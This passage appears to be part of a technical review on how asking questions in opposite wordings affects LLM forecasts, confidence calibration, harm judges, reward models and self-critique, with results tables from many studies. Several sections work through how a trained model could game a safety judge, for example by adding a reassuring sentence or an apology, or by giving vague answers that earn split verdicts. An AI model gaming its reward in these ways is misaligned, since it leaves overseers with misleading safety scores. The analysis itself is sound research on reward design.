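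Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them consistent. For each question, their system asked the model for the probability of the event and of its negation, then averaged the log-odds of the two answers. The combined forecasts can still be inconsistent, because negating a negated question produces a new wording with its own forecast. So they also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times.

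As a separate experiment, they combined each forecast with the forecast for a paraphrase. This serves as a control, since it also uses two forecasts but keeps the polarity the same. These are the results on the news questions:

| GPT-4o-mini's forecasts | Negated pairs that failed | Average violation over ten checks | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Combined with the negation, once | 33% | 0.036 | 0.204 |
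| Combined with the negation, four times | 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Combined with a paraphrase, once | 49% | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Combined with a paraphrase, four times | 44% | 0.026 | 0.175 |

Combining with the negation reduced failures on the negation check as intended, to only 9% of pairs after four rounds. But it made the forecasts less accurate, and less consistent on the other checks taken together. Combining with a paraphrase barely affected the negation check and made the forecasts more accurate. Both versions averaged log-odds, so the combining rule can't explain the difference.

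Paleka and colleagues conclude only that they saw no reliable improvement in accuracy. That caution is reasonable, because they tested one small model from 2024 and give no margins of error for these losses. Still, the table gives no evidence that the opposite wording helps more than a second wording with the same polarity.

### Why consistency doesn't bring accuracy

A probability passes the negation check, however wrong it is, as long as it and the probability given to the negation add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better. They also cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between a model's consistency across paraphrases and its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions.

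Repairing an inconsistent pair can make a good answer worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one, and the smallest change that fixes this is to set both to 45%. If the right probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

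For a reversed pair, the balanced score's Brier loss is the average of the two separate losses minus a quarter of the squared pair gap. Averaging therefore gives a lower loss than the original question alone only if the negated question's loss exceeds the original's by less than half the squared gap. With a gap of 0.2, that margin is 0.02, so averaging can increase the loss if negation makes the question even slightly harder for the model.

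### The same test on a newer model

Yuan and colleagues report the figures needed to apply this condition to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. GPT-5.1 used web search to forecast the answers to 1,587 questions that a public benchmark published between May and July 2026. Another model wrote a negated version of each question, and a manual review of 50 pairs found no mistakes.

The negated questions had a loss of 0.176, compared with 0.152 for the originals. The mean squared pair gap was 0.047, and half of that is slightly less than the difference between the two losses. Averaging the two answers would therefore not have improved on using the original questions alone.

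Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten forecasts of each original question, and their result can be used to estimate the effect of averaging only two. Averaging ten independent forecasts removes nine-tenths of the loss due to chance, and averaging two removes half.

| GPT-5.1's forecasts | Brier loss | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, once | 0.1517 | Reported |
| Negated question, once | 0.1765 | Reported |
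| One of each, averaged | 0.1524 | Calculated |
| Original question twice, averaged | 0.1461 | Calculated |
| Original question ten times, averaged | 0.1417 | Reported |

Using the second call to repeat the original question would have cut the error by almost 4%, while using it to ask the negated question would have left the error practically unchanged.

Most of the inconsistency is also due to chance. Averaging ten forecasts of every question, including the negated ones, reduced the mean squared gap by 76%. Averaging repeats can't remove a lasting effect of wording, so at least three-quarters of the squared gap came from random variation. With unlimited repeats, the calculated loss is about 0.141 for the original wording and 0.142 for the average of both wordings, so adding the opposite question wouldn't help even a forecaster with no random error.

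These calculations use the balanced score and treat repeated forecasts as independent. The forecasts are based on web searches and probably vary more from run to run than a judge's verdicts on a fixed text.

Yuan and colleagues also tried enforcing several rules at once. For each event, they collected about seven related forecasts, including the negation, and made the smallest changes that removed every contradiction. This lowered the error by 2.8%, less than half the 6.6% reduction from averaging ten repeats. When they instead asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but the error rose by 4.0%.

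Their own method did best. They trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each of the related forecasts and produce new probabilities, which lowered the error by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency. But the consistency doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. The error fell by 9.7% when they left consistency out of the training objective, and by 8.9% when the model was given ten forecasts of the same question instead of related ones. Without the written reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%.

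This suggests that when a judge calls a text harmful under one wording and safe under the opposite wording, a developer could have another model read both explanations instead of averaging the verdicts. However, Yuan and colleagues' results come from forecasting, and they had to train the model that did the reading.

### When models pass the check

Small open models fail the negation check even on simple questions. Imel and Qi tested three of them on invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. All three gave inconsistent probabilities, with discrepancies two to ten times larger than the change caused by a paraphrase. In their simulations of agents that exchange opinions, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, gave pairs of probabilities that summed to 1.18 on average.

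They also simulated groups of agents and averaged the answers to each claim with the reversed answers to its opposite. By the final round, the averaged answers were more accurate than those from the better of the two wordings for only one of the three models.

Newer and larger models can pass consistency checks when the prompt contains everything they need. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short sets of records from which an exact probability can be calculated. For every model, the median total across these simple checks was within 0.02 of 1.

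The models had more trouble when they had to reason about something the records didn't state. In one item, newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked for the probability of closure directly, then for the probability that one newspaper was careful, and then for the probability of closure if it was careful and if it was careless. The last three answers together imply a probability of closure, which should equal the direct answer. The average difference between the two ranged from 0.08 log-odds (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 0.37 (Claude Haiku 5.5).

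Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which separated contradictions that persisted across wordings from variation between them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average discrepancy of 0.26. Most of GLM's discrepancy changed from one wording to the next, so averaging several wordings would reduce it. Much more of Gemini's stayed the same, and averaging wouldn't remove that part.

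Within every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The discrepancies were less useful for deciding which answer to trust. When they were large, the indirect answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A developer could send such cases to a person for review, even without knowing how to correct them.

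Whether a model passes also depends on how researchers measure its probability. *Beyond Calibration* tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 statements and their negations. The average pair gap was −0.264 when the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its first word, and +0.054 when they asked it to write a number instead. Because the gaps have opposite signs, a correction based on one method would push the other's results in the wrong direction.

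The probabilities the model wrote out look more consistent than they are. Only 11.9% of the pairs had a sum more than 0.1 away from 1, but 70% of the probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. Two such answers sum to exactly 1 if the model gives one of each, and contradict each other if it gives the same one twice. In 57 of the 480 pairs (also 11.9%), the model put a statement and its negation on the same side of 0.5.

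### Dividing confidence among several alternatives

DINCO, a related method devised by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, has improved confidence estimates. It has the model generate several alternative answers instead of asking about the negation of the original one. It then asks for the model's confidence in each one separately and corrects for inflation by dividing the confidence in the original answer by the total.

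DINCO uses a small language model to find alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer, and gives them less weight. It then averages the result with self-consistency, the share of freshly sampled answers that match the original.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin mainly measure calibration error. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 0.20. DINCO's average error was lower than that of the best existing method by 0.077 on trivia questions, 0.092 on harder factual questions and 0.055 on claims in generated biographies. Averaging their results over the models in the main tests shows what each ingredient achieves alone:

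| Task | Confidence as stated | Divided by the total | Self-consistency | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (four small models) | 0.279 | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.110 |
| Harder facts (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.478 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Biographies (two small models) | 0.480 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.124 |

Division alone beat the best existing method by 0.027, 0.046 and 0.023 on the three tasks. This is between a third and a half of DINCO's advantage, and the rest came from combining division with self-consistency. More sampling could not replace division, at least for Qwen3-8B on trivia, where self-consistency with 100 samples was still less well calibrated than DINCO with five samples and five alternatives.

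Neither self-consistency nor division helped every time. Adding self-consistency raised the error of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.084 to 0.177 on trivia. For the larger Qwen3-32B, division alone raised the error from 0.153 to 0.194, although the full method lowered it to 0.065. That model's stated confidence was already fairly well calibrated, so division may have overcorrected it.

Better calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a version of DINCO for models that return only text, not token probabilities. For GPT-4.1, this version had a lower calibration error than self-consistency (0.161 against 0.220). But a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one only 61% of the time, compared with 75% for self-consistency. A harm filter's developer needs scores that separate harmful texts from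 harmless ones, so this second measure may matter more than calibration error.

### Why alternatives reveal what a negation hides

One of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples shows an error that a negated question could miss. They asked GPT-4.1 how many years a certain official had served as Mufti of Tunisia. The model answered two, with 100% confidence, but the right answer was three. When asked separately about each of the other nine numbers from one to ten, it gave 100% confidence to seven of them and 80% to the other two. Dividing its confidence in "two years" by the total for all ten answers reduced it to about 10%. If the model had also given 0% to "it was not two years", it would have passed the negation check.

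The Bayesian Sampler, a theory of how people estimate probabilities, predicts this difference. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. When the models repeated a judgment, their answers varied most for middling probabilities and least near 0 and 1, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the theory may explain both findings.

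According to the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines N cases and counts how often the event happens. Because N is small, the person then hedges, as if β further cases had gone each way. For an event with probability p, the average estimate is:

(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose N is 4, β is 1, and ten birth years are equally likely. Each year has a true probability of 0.1, but the average estimate is 1.4 / 6, or 0.233. The estimate for the negation is 4.6 / 6, or 0.767. The two sum to exactly 1, so the negation check doesn't detect the error, and the balanced score stays at 0.233. The estimates for all ten years sum to 2.33, and dividing each estimate by that total gives the correct 0.1. This correction is exact only because the years are equally likely, but the total would be above 1 for any set of three or more alternatives, which would reveal the error.

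Hedging can't be the whole explanation for language models, because it predicts that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1 on average, and Qwen3-4B's summed to 1.18. A model could have both a pull toward "yes" and a tendency to find every alternative plausible, and a reversed pair can reveal only the pull toward "yes".

DINCO has two further advantages over a negated question. Its alternatives all have the same form, such as "born in 1980" and "born in 1990", so it is more plausible that the bias is equally strong in each. The direction of the needed correction was also known, since the models were badly overconfident, and DINCO's division can only lower a confidence or leave it unchanged. The forecasts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 had no such obvious fault, and combining them with their negations could raise or lower them.

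Division works only if the alternatives are incompatible. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin left out the step that checks this, Qwen3-8B's calibration error on trivia after division rose from 0.171 to 0.358, above the 0.240 for its unadjusted confidence. A developer who divided a judge's confidence in "harmful" by its total confidence in "harmful", "offensive" and "misleading" would make the same mistake, because one text can be all three.

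### Looking for consistency inside a model

Burns and colleagues applied the negation check to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a small classifier without using any right answers. If the classifier gives the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, training minimises:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

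A classifier that always outputs 0.5 would make the squared pair gap on the left zero. The term on the right penalises such outputs, adding 0.25 to the loss for two outputs of 0.5 but only 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version's activations, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the attached word.

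Across six models and ten datasets, the classifier was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues hoped such a method could find knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output doesn't match it.

Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many features besides truth also flip between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and some reviews mention the director. A classifier could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version whenever the director appears, and the reverse for all other reviews. Its probabilities always sum to 1 and it is never undecided, so it scores perfectly without tracking whether the reviews are positive.

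Farquhar and colleagues proved that a classifier can satisfy the training objective using any feature that divides the questions into two groups. In their experiments, the classifier sometimes learned a prominent feature of the text instead of the right answer. The objective also doesn't determine which output means "true", because swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the loss unchanged. Someone has to check the classifier against at least a few known answers to find out.

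The accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured suggests that the right answer was often the most prominent feature in their datasets, but they needed labels to find that out. A developer who trained such a classifier to detect harm might get one that detects mentions of weapons instead. Its probabilities for "harmful" and "not harmful" would still sum to 1. The developer would need labelled texts to expose the mistake, either harmless ones that mention weapons, such as a museum's description of a sword, or harmful ones that don't, such as instructions for poisoning someone.

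## Reward models and self-critique

A wrong score from a reward model can change how another model behaves from then on, whereas a wrong verdict from a judge affects one text. How a developer can apply opposite wordings depends on the type of reward model. A classic reward model scores responses without receiving a question such as "is this harmful?", so the developer can reverse only the wording of the prompt that the response answers. A generative reward model is a language model that assesses responses on request, so the developer can also ask it the opposite question. In self-critique, the developer can reverse the instruction, telling a model either to look for errors in its answer or to be confident in it.

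### Scoring the best and worst things ever

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, reversed the prompt for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They first had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst".

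"Greatest" and "best" produced very similar scores. "Worst" did not reverse the ranking, as it would have if it were simply their opposite. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both "best" and "worst", and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

The prompt's wording also affected how sharply the models distinguished between words of different sentiment. Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that rates the sentiment of words from −5 to 5, and measured how steeply the models' scores changed with sentiment. When the prompt asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models.

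This may matter for how developers collect training data. Human raters usually choose the better of two responses, not the worse one. Christian and colleagues suggest that this practice could leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which matter most for preventing harm.

### Subtracting one score from the other

A developer might try to cancel the effect of the wording by subtracting a word's score for "worst" from its score for "best". A simple model shows what this would do. Let v be how good the model rates the thing itself, and let a be how acceptable the word is as an answer to either prompt:

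score for "best" = v + a

score for "worst" = −v + a

Half the difference between the scores is v, and half their sum is a. The algebra is the same as for a reversed pair, with a in place of the pull toward "yes". Unlike that pull, which is pure error, a contains information that a reward needs. Suppose "depends" scores 3 on both prompts and a fragment of computer code scores −10 on both. Half the difference is zero for each, so a developer who trained on it would reward the code fragment as much as the word. Subtraction may help researchers study the values a reward model encodes, but it's a poor replacement for the reward.

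Half the difference between the two scores may not recover even v, depending on how strongly each score responds to positive and negative words. Suppose the "best" score changes by 2 points per step of sentiment among positive words and by 1 point among negative words, and these sizes are swapped for "worst". Half the difference then changes by 1.5 points per step for both kinds of word, so the imbalance disappears. If the "worst" score instead changes by 1.5 points for both kinds, half the difference changes by 1.75 points among positive words and 1.25 among negative ones. Only half of the models reversed their pattern, so a developer can't assume that the imbalance would cancel.

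Common words raise a similar problem because reward models tended to give them higher scores. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, this effect was statistically significant in two of the ten models for "best" and eight for "worst". These counts don't measure the size of the effect, but if word frequency does matter more for "worst", subtracting the "worst" score would leave a penalty on common words.

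One model scored "homosexuals" near the bottom as an answer to "greatest". Christian and colleagues suspect this happens because words for minority groups often appear in the responses that raters rejected. If the model penalises the word in any response, subtracting its score for "worst" from its score for "greatest" will cancel the penalty, because both scores will be low. But subtraction will preserve the prejudice if the model rates the word a good answer to "worst".

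The difference between the two scores also has no natural zero. Training doesn't fix the general level of a classic reward model's scores for a prompt, so the "best" and "worst" prompts may have different levels, and half of that gap ends up in the result. This doesn't affect the ranking of the words, but a developer would need labelled examples to find which score separates good words from bad ones.

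### Values that reverse and values that don't

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with 27 positive and 27 negative prompts. They grouped the words with dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. On positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Both differences reversed on negative prompts.

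A preference that reverses when the question is reversed behaves like a stance, and subtracting the scores for the two wordings would not remove it. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before any training on human preferences. To remove this difference, a developer would therefore have to change the model or its training, because balancing the prompts would not be enough.

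Other differences didn't reverse. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the prompts were positive or negative. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, again with both kinds of prompt. A researcher who used only positive prompts would have concluded that Llama-based reward models value authority more. The negative prompts make that conclusion doubtful, since the models may simply score such words higher whatever the prompt. Scores for one-word answers may also be a poor guide to how reward models treat full responses.

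### Rewards built from opposed instructions

Some training methods use opposite wordings to create the reward. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer each user twice, once when instructed to be harmless and once when instructed to be harmful. They automatically labelled the answer given under the "harmless" instruction as the better one and trained a reward model on these pairs. They recommend making the two instructions as similar as possible, ideally differing only in words such as "harmless" and "harmful", because the reward model may otherwise learn to reward unrelated differences between the answers.

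They compared this with the more usual approach, in which a model writes two answers under the same instruction and then judges which is better. These are the percentages of human preferences that the resulting reward models predicted correctly:

| Task and size of the model that made the data | Labels from a judge | Labels from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 35.6% | 52.4% |
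| Harmlessness, 30B | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66.2% | 66.7% |

The opposed instructions helped most where the judge's labels were less accurate than guessing, which would score 50%, and even then the result was barely better than chance.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting answers but had the judge relabel them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the harmlessness results from the original labels 86% of the time. With the 30B model, this fell to 54.6%, and relabelling gave better results for helpfulness and story outlines. The advantage of labelling by instruction shrank as the judge improved and may be smaller still with current models.

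RLCD doesn't ask two questions about one text. It produces two texts under opposite instructions, so no bias toward "yes" enters the labels and there is nothing to average. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, came closer to a reversed pair by scoring each text under both instructions. One told the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the other told it that it could generate any content regardless of ethics. The score for a response a to a request q is:

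log (probability of a given the ethical instruction and q) − log (probability of a given the unrestricted instruction and q)

A response's score is its log probability under the ethical instruction minus its log probability under the unrestricted one, so anything that changes both equally cancels. The reward for preferring one response to another is the difference between their scores. Suppose a careful response has log probabilities of −40 under the ethical instruction and −55 under the unrestricted one, and a careless response has −30 and −28. The careless response is more probable under both instructions, perhaps because it is shorter, but it scores −2 and the careful one scores 15, so the reward for preferring the careful one is 17.

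Ratios like this can become extreme for text that is improbable under both instructions. Liu and colleagues restricted the score to a fixed range, presumably for this reason or a similar one. In a related measure that compares two models, Christian and colleagues gave less weight to tokens that had a low probability under both.

Liu and colleagues tested how often the score picked the response that people preferred, and compared it with asking the same model in words which response was better:

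| Model and method | Responses the model wrote itself | Responses from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked in words | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, opposed instructions | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, asked in words | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, opposed instructions | 80.4% | 53.6% |

The method worked well on the models' own responses but hardly better than chance on responses they hadn't written. A likely reason is that the models had written their own responses under the same two instructions, so the score could succeed by detecting which instruction had produced each response, without measuring harm in general. A developer couldn't use the method to filter texts from other sources.

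Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their method and had GPT-4 compare the results. The full method beat a version that wrote both responses under the same instruction by 53% to 24%, and the rest were ties. It beat a version without the score by only 30% to 17%, so writing under opposite instructions seems to have helped more than scoring under them. These comparisons don't include a score based on the ethical instruction alone, so they don't show how much the subtraction adds.

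Newer methods apply the same subtraction to each token but reverse an example in the prompt instead of an instruction. *RLCSD* (2026) compares the probability of a token after the model has seen a correct solution with its average probability after several incorrect ones. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) uses half the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is the same as half the difference between two log scores. There are many ways to be wrong, so a wrong solution isn't the exact opposite of a right one. Averaging over several wrong solutions makes the result depend less on any particular mistake.

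### Training on a balanced score

A developer could ask a generative reward model both "is this harmful?" and "is this safe?" and train another model on the balanced score. None of the experiments described here did this, so any prediction of its effects has to rest on reasoning and on experiments with other imperfect rewards.

Asking the opposite question as well may help a reward model less than it helps a filter. When training compares log-odds rewards within a group of responses to one prompt, a bias toward "yes" that is the same for every response already cancels, so the opposite question adds nothing. It can help if the bias differs between responses but is equally strong in both questions about any one response. It can also help with yes/no rewards, because the same bias can change the reward for some responses and not others.

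Removing a bias in one direction could still be worthwhile. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training models with a faulty checker that accepted some wrong numerical answers. Training went worse when the accepted errors were all on one side of the right answer than when they were on both sides, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate. The experiment didn't involve the wording of questions, but it shows that a checker's average error rate doesn't determine how much its errors harm training.

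Balancing would not remove other errors. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models that checked their own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, although almost every answer they rejected was wrong. If the form of the question causes this leniency, asking whether the answer is incorrect might help. But if a model cannot recognize its own mistake, it will approve the answer under both wordings, and training on the balanced score will reinforce the mistake.

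Training also gives a model an incentive to exploit whichever question is easier to influence. Suppose a judge gives a 0.4 probability of "yes" when asked whether a response is harmful and 0.6 when asked whether it is safe. The balanced safety score is the average of 1 − 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.6. Making the content safer changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7 and raises the score to 0.7. Adding a reassuring sentence changes only the answer about safety, to 0.95, but raises the score to 0.775. Training would therefore favour the reassuring sentence, which would not have raised the score if the judge had been asked only about harm.

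A developer could instead reward the lower of the two safety estimates, 1 − h and s. The safer content would then score 0.7 and the reassuring sentence 0.6. But this rule no longer cancels a pull toward "yes" or "no", because it uses only the less favourable answer. It also wouldn't stop tricks that fool the judge on both questions, such as the apology that made harmful text look safer to the judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

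If the judge answers only yes or no, training could reward vague responses. A response that gets contradictory verdicts has a balanced score of 0.5. If every other response in its group is clearly harmful and scores 0, training will reinforce the one that scored 0.5. GPT-5's two "no" answers about stealing from a charity show how a vague response can get contradictory verdicts.

### "Find the errors" and "be confident"

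In self-critique, a request to find errors pushes a model to change its answer, and a request to be confident pushes it to keep the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, compared both with simply asking the question again. They measured the share of right answers that the model kept and the share of wrong answers that it corrected. These determine its final accuracy:

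final accuracy = first accuracy × share kept + (1 − first accuracy) × share corrected

They tested only Llama 3 8B with the three instructions. The accuracy figures below for "be confident" and "find errors" come from putting their results into this formula, after correcting one misprinted general knowledge figure to match their stated average:

| Instruction | Right answers kept (average) | Wrong answers corrected (average) | Maths | General knowledge | Yes/no questions |
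|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | – | – | 71.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Ask again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| Be confident | 96.2% | 14.6% | 75.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Find errors | 67.8% | 48.7% | 69.1% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

When told to look for errors, the model corrected the most wrong answers but also made so many right ones wrong that it would have done better to keep its first answers. The neutral instruction produced the most accurate answers on all three tasks.

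The opposite instructions also had unequal effects. Compared with asking again, the share of right answers kept fell by 23 percentage points with "find errors" and rose by only 5 with "be confident". Choosing between the two revised answers at random would give an accuracy of about 72.5% in maths, compared with 78.1% for the neutral instruction. A better rule for combining the two answers might raise accuracy, but the neutral instruction needs only one call.

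Which wording works best depends on how many first answers are right. With the average rates in the table, looking for errors beats asking again only if fewer than about 46% of the first answers are right, and encouraging confidence works best only if more than about 74% are. These thresholds are rough because the rates differ between tasks, but they help explain why a critique request that presupposes harm can make sense in *Constitutional AI*, where the first answers were responses to harmful requests and many probably needed changing. The same request applied to ordinary conversations could spoil harmless answers.

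Balancing the examples in the prompt had much the same effect as a neutral instruction. Yang and colleagues showed the model four examples of self-correction. More examples of keeping a right answer made the model keep more of its answers, right or wrong, and more examples of correcting a wrong answer made it change more of them. With two of each, it behaved about as it did with no examples.

Training on examples of both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones did improve accuracy. On the yes/no questions, Llama 2 7B reached 63.8% after self-correction with ordinary training. When the researchers trained it only to correct wrong answers, it corrected 98.9% of them but kept just 1.3% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell to 41.5%. A mixture of both kinds of example raised accuracy to 74.0%. The mixture could teach the model when to change an answer because the researchers knew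 which answers were right. Opposite instructions without labels don't provide that information.

A developer can also ask for a verdict instead of telling the model what to look for. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses pairs such as "is it true that...?" and "is it false that...?", partly because "is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. These questions are closer to a true reversed pair than "find errors" and "be confident", which encourage different actions. But evidence on critique wording is limited, and the results from one small 2024 model may not hold for current ones.

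### Showing a model the opposite wording

DeFrame, Lim and colleagues' method for reducing social bias, shows the model both wordings before it revises its answer. The unfavourable wordings had produced more bias on the social-bias test BBQ, but results on two other tests show that this pattern isn't general.

When the eight models wrote free responses to 520 prompts about stereotypes, all of them gave harmful responses more often to the favourable wordings (5.3% on average) than to the unfavourable ones (2.5%). Lim and colleagues explain that stereotypes are harder to recognise in positive wording. A developer who tested only the unfavourable wording, because it looked riskier on BBQ, would have missed most of these harmful responses.

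The other test asked for yes/no decisions about people, with "yes" favourable in one wording and "no" favourable in the other. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men by 0.215 log-odds in the positive wording and disfavoured them by 0.247 in the negative wording, because it said "yes" more readily about non-binary people in both. The average is −0.016, so the model has almost no consistent preference, but a person affected by either decision would still have been treated differently. Llama 3.1 8B favoured non-binary people in both wordings, by 0.244 and 0.299, so averaging would not remove that bias.

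DeFrame takes four calls: one each for the first answer, the opposite wording, the guidelines and the revision. Lim and colleagues added the last three steps one at a time, starting with revision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps between the positive and negative wordings were:

| Steps included | BBQ, disability | BBQ, gender | BBQ, race | Harmful responses | Gap in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
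| None | −12.3 | −3.9 | −6.0 | 4.7% | 3.1 |
| Revision | +2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 | 2.9% | 2.4 |
| Revision and guidelines | +3.4 | −2.8 | +0.8 | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Revision, guidelines and opposite wording | +0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 | 1.7% | 1.7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary for a reliable reduction. For this model, though, the opposite wording made a large difference only to the disability gap. Without it, revision and guidelines produced about four-fifths of the drop in harmful responses. The comparison also lacks a control in which the model sees a paraphrase with the same polarity.

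The BBQ results are also limited as evidence about judges, because "unknown" was always the right answer. A model that became cautious and answered "unknown" every time would show no bias and no gap. A harm filter has to decide, so the same caution could make it less useful.

With two independent calls, the developer can see any disagreement between the answers, whereas DeFrame is meant to resolve it before the developer sees an answer. Seeing the opposite wording can help the model notice something it missed. But the model now sees both wordings whichever one the question started with, so its answers may become more alike whether or not they become more accurate.

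A model may also abandon a good answer when it sees an opposing one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) recorded two small models' answers to 327 questions, then showed each model an opposing case. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma 2 9B only 25%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, they ended with the right answer 84% and 93% of the time. The models had mostly learned to give way, regardless of who was right. A reworded question probably puts less pressure on a model than an argument does, but a developer who pastes the explanation for "safe" into the prompt about "harmful" would risk the same problem.

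Abbasloo and Cheng used training to make models less likely to abandon right answers after self-critique. The model wrote an answer, argued against it in a separate context without seeing the right answer, then judged whether the objection was valid before answering again. They penalised abandoning a right answer and rejecting a valid objection equally, because penalising only one would teach the model either to reject objections or to give in to them. The trained models gave up right answers less often than models trained in other ways, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. As with the mixed examples in self-correction, the reward required known right answers, which a developer who uses opposite wordings for lack of labels doesn't have.
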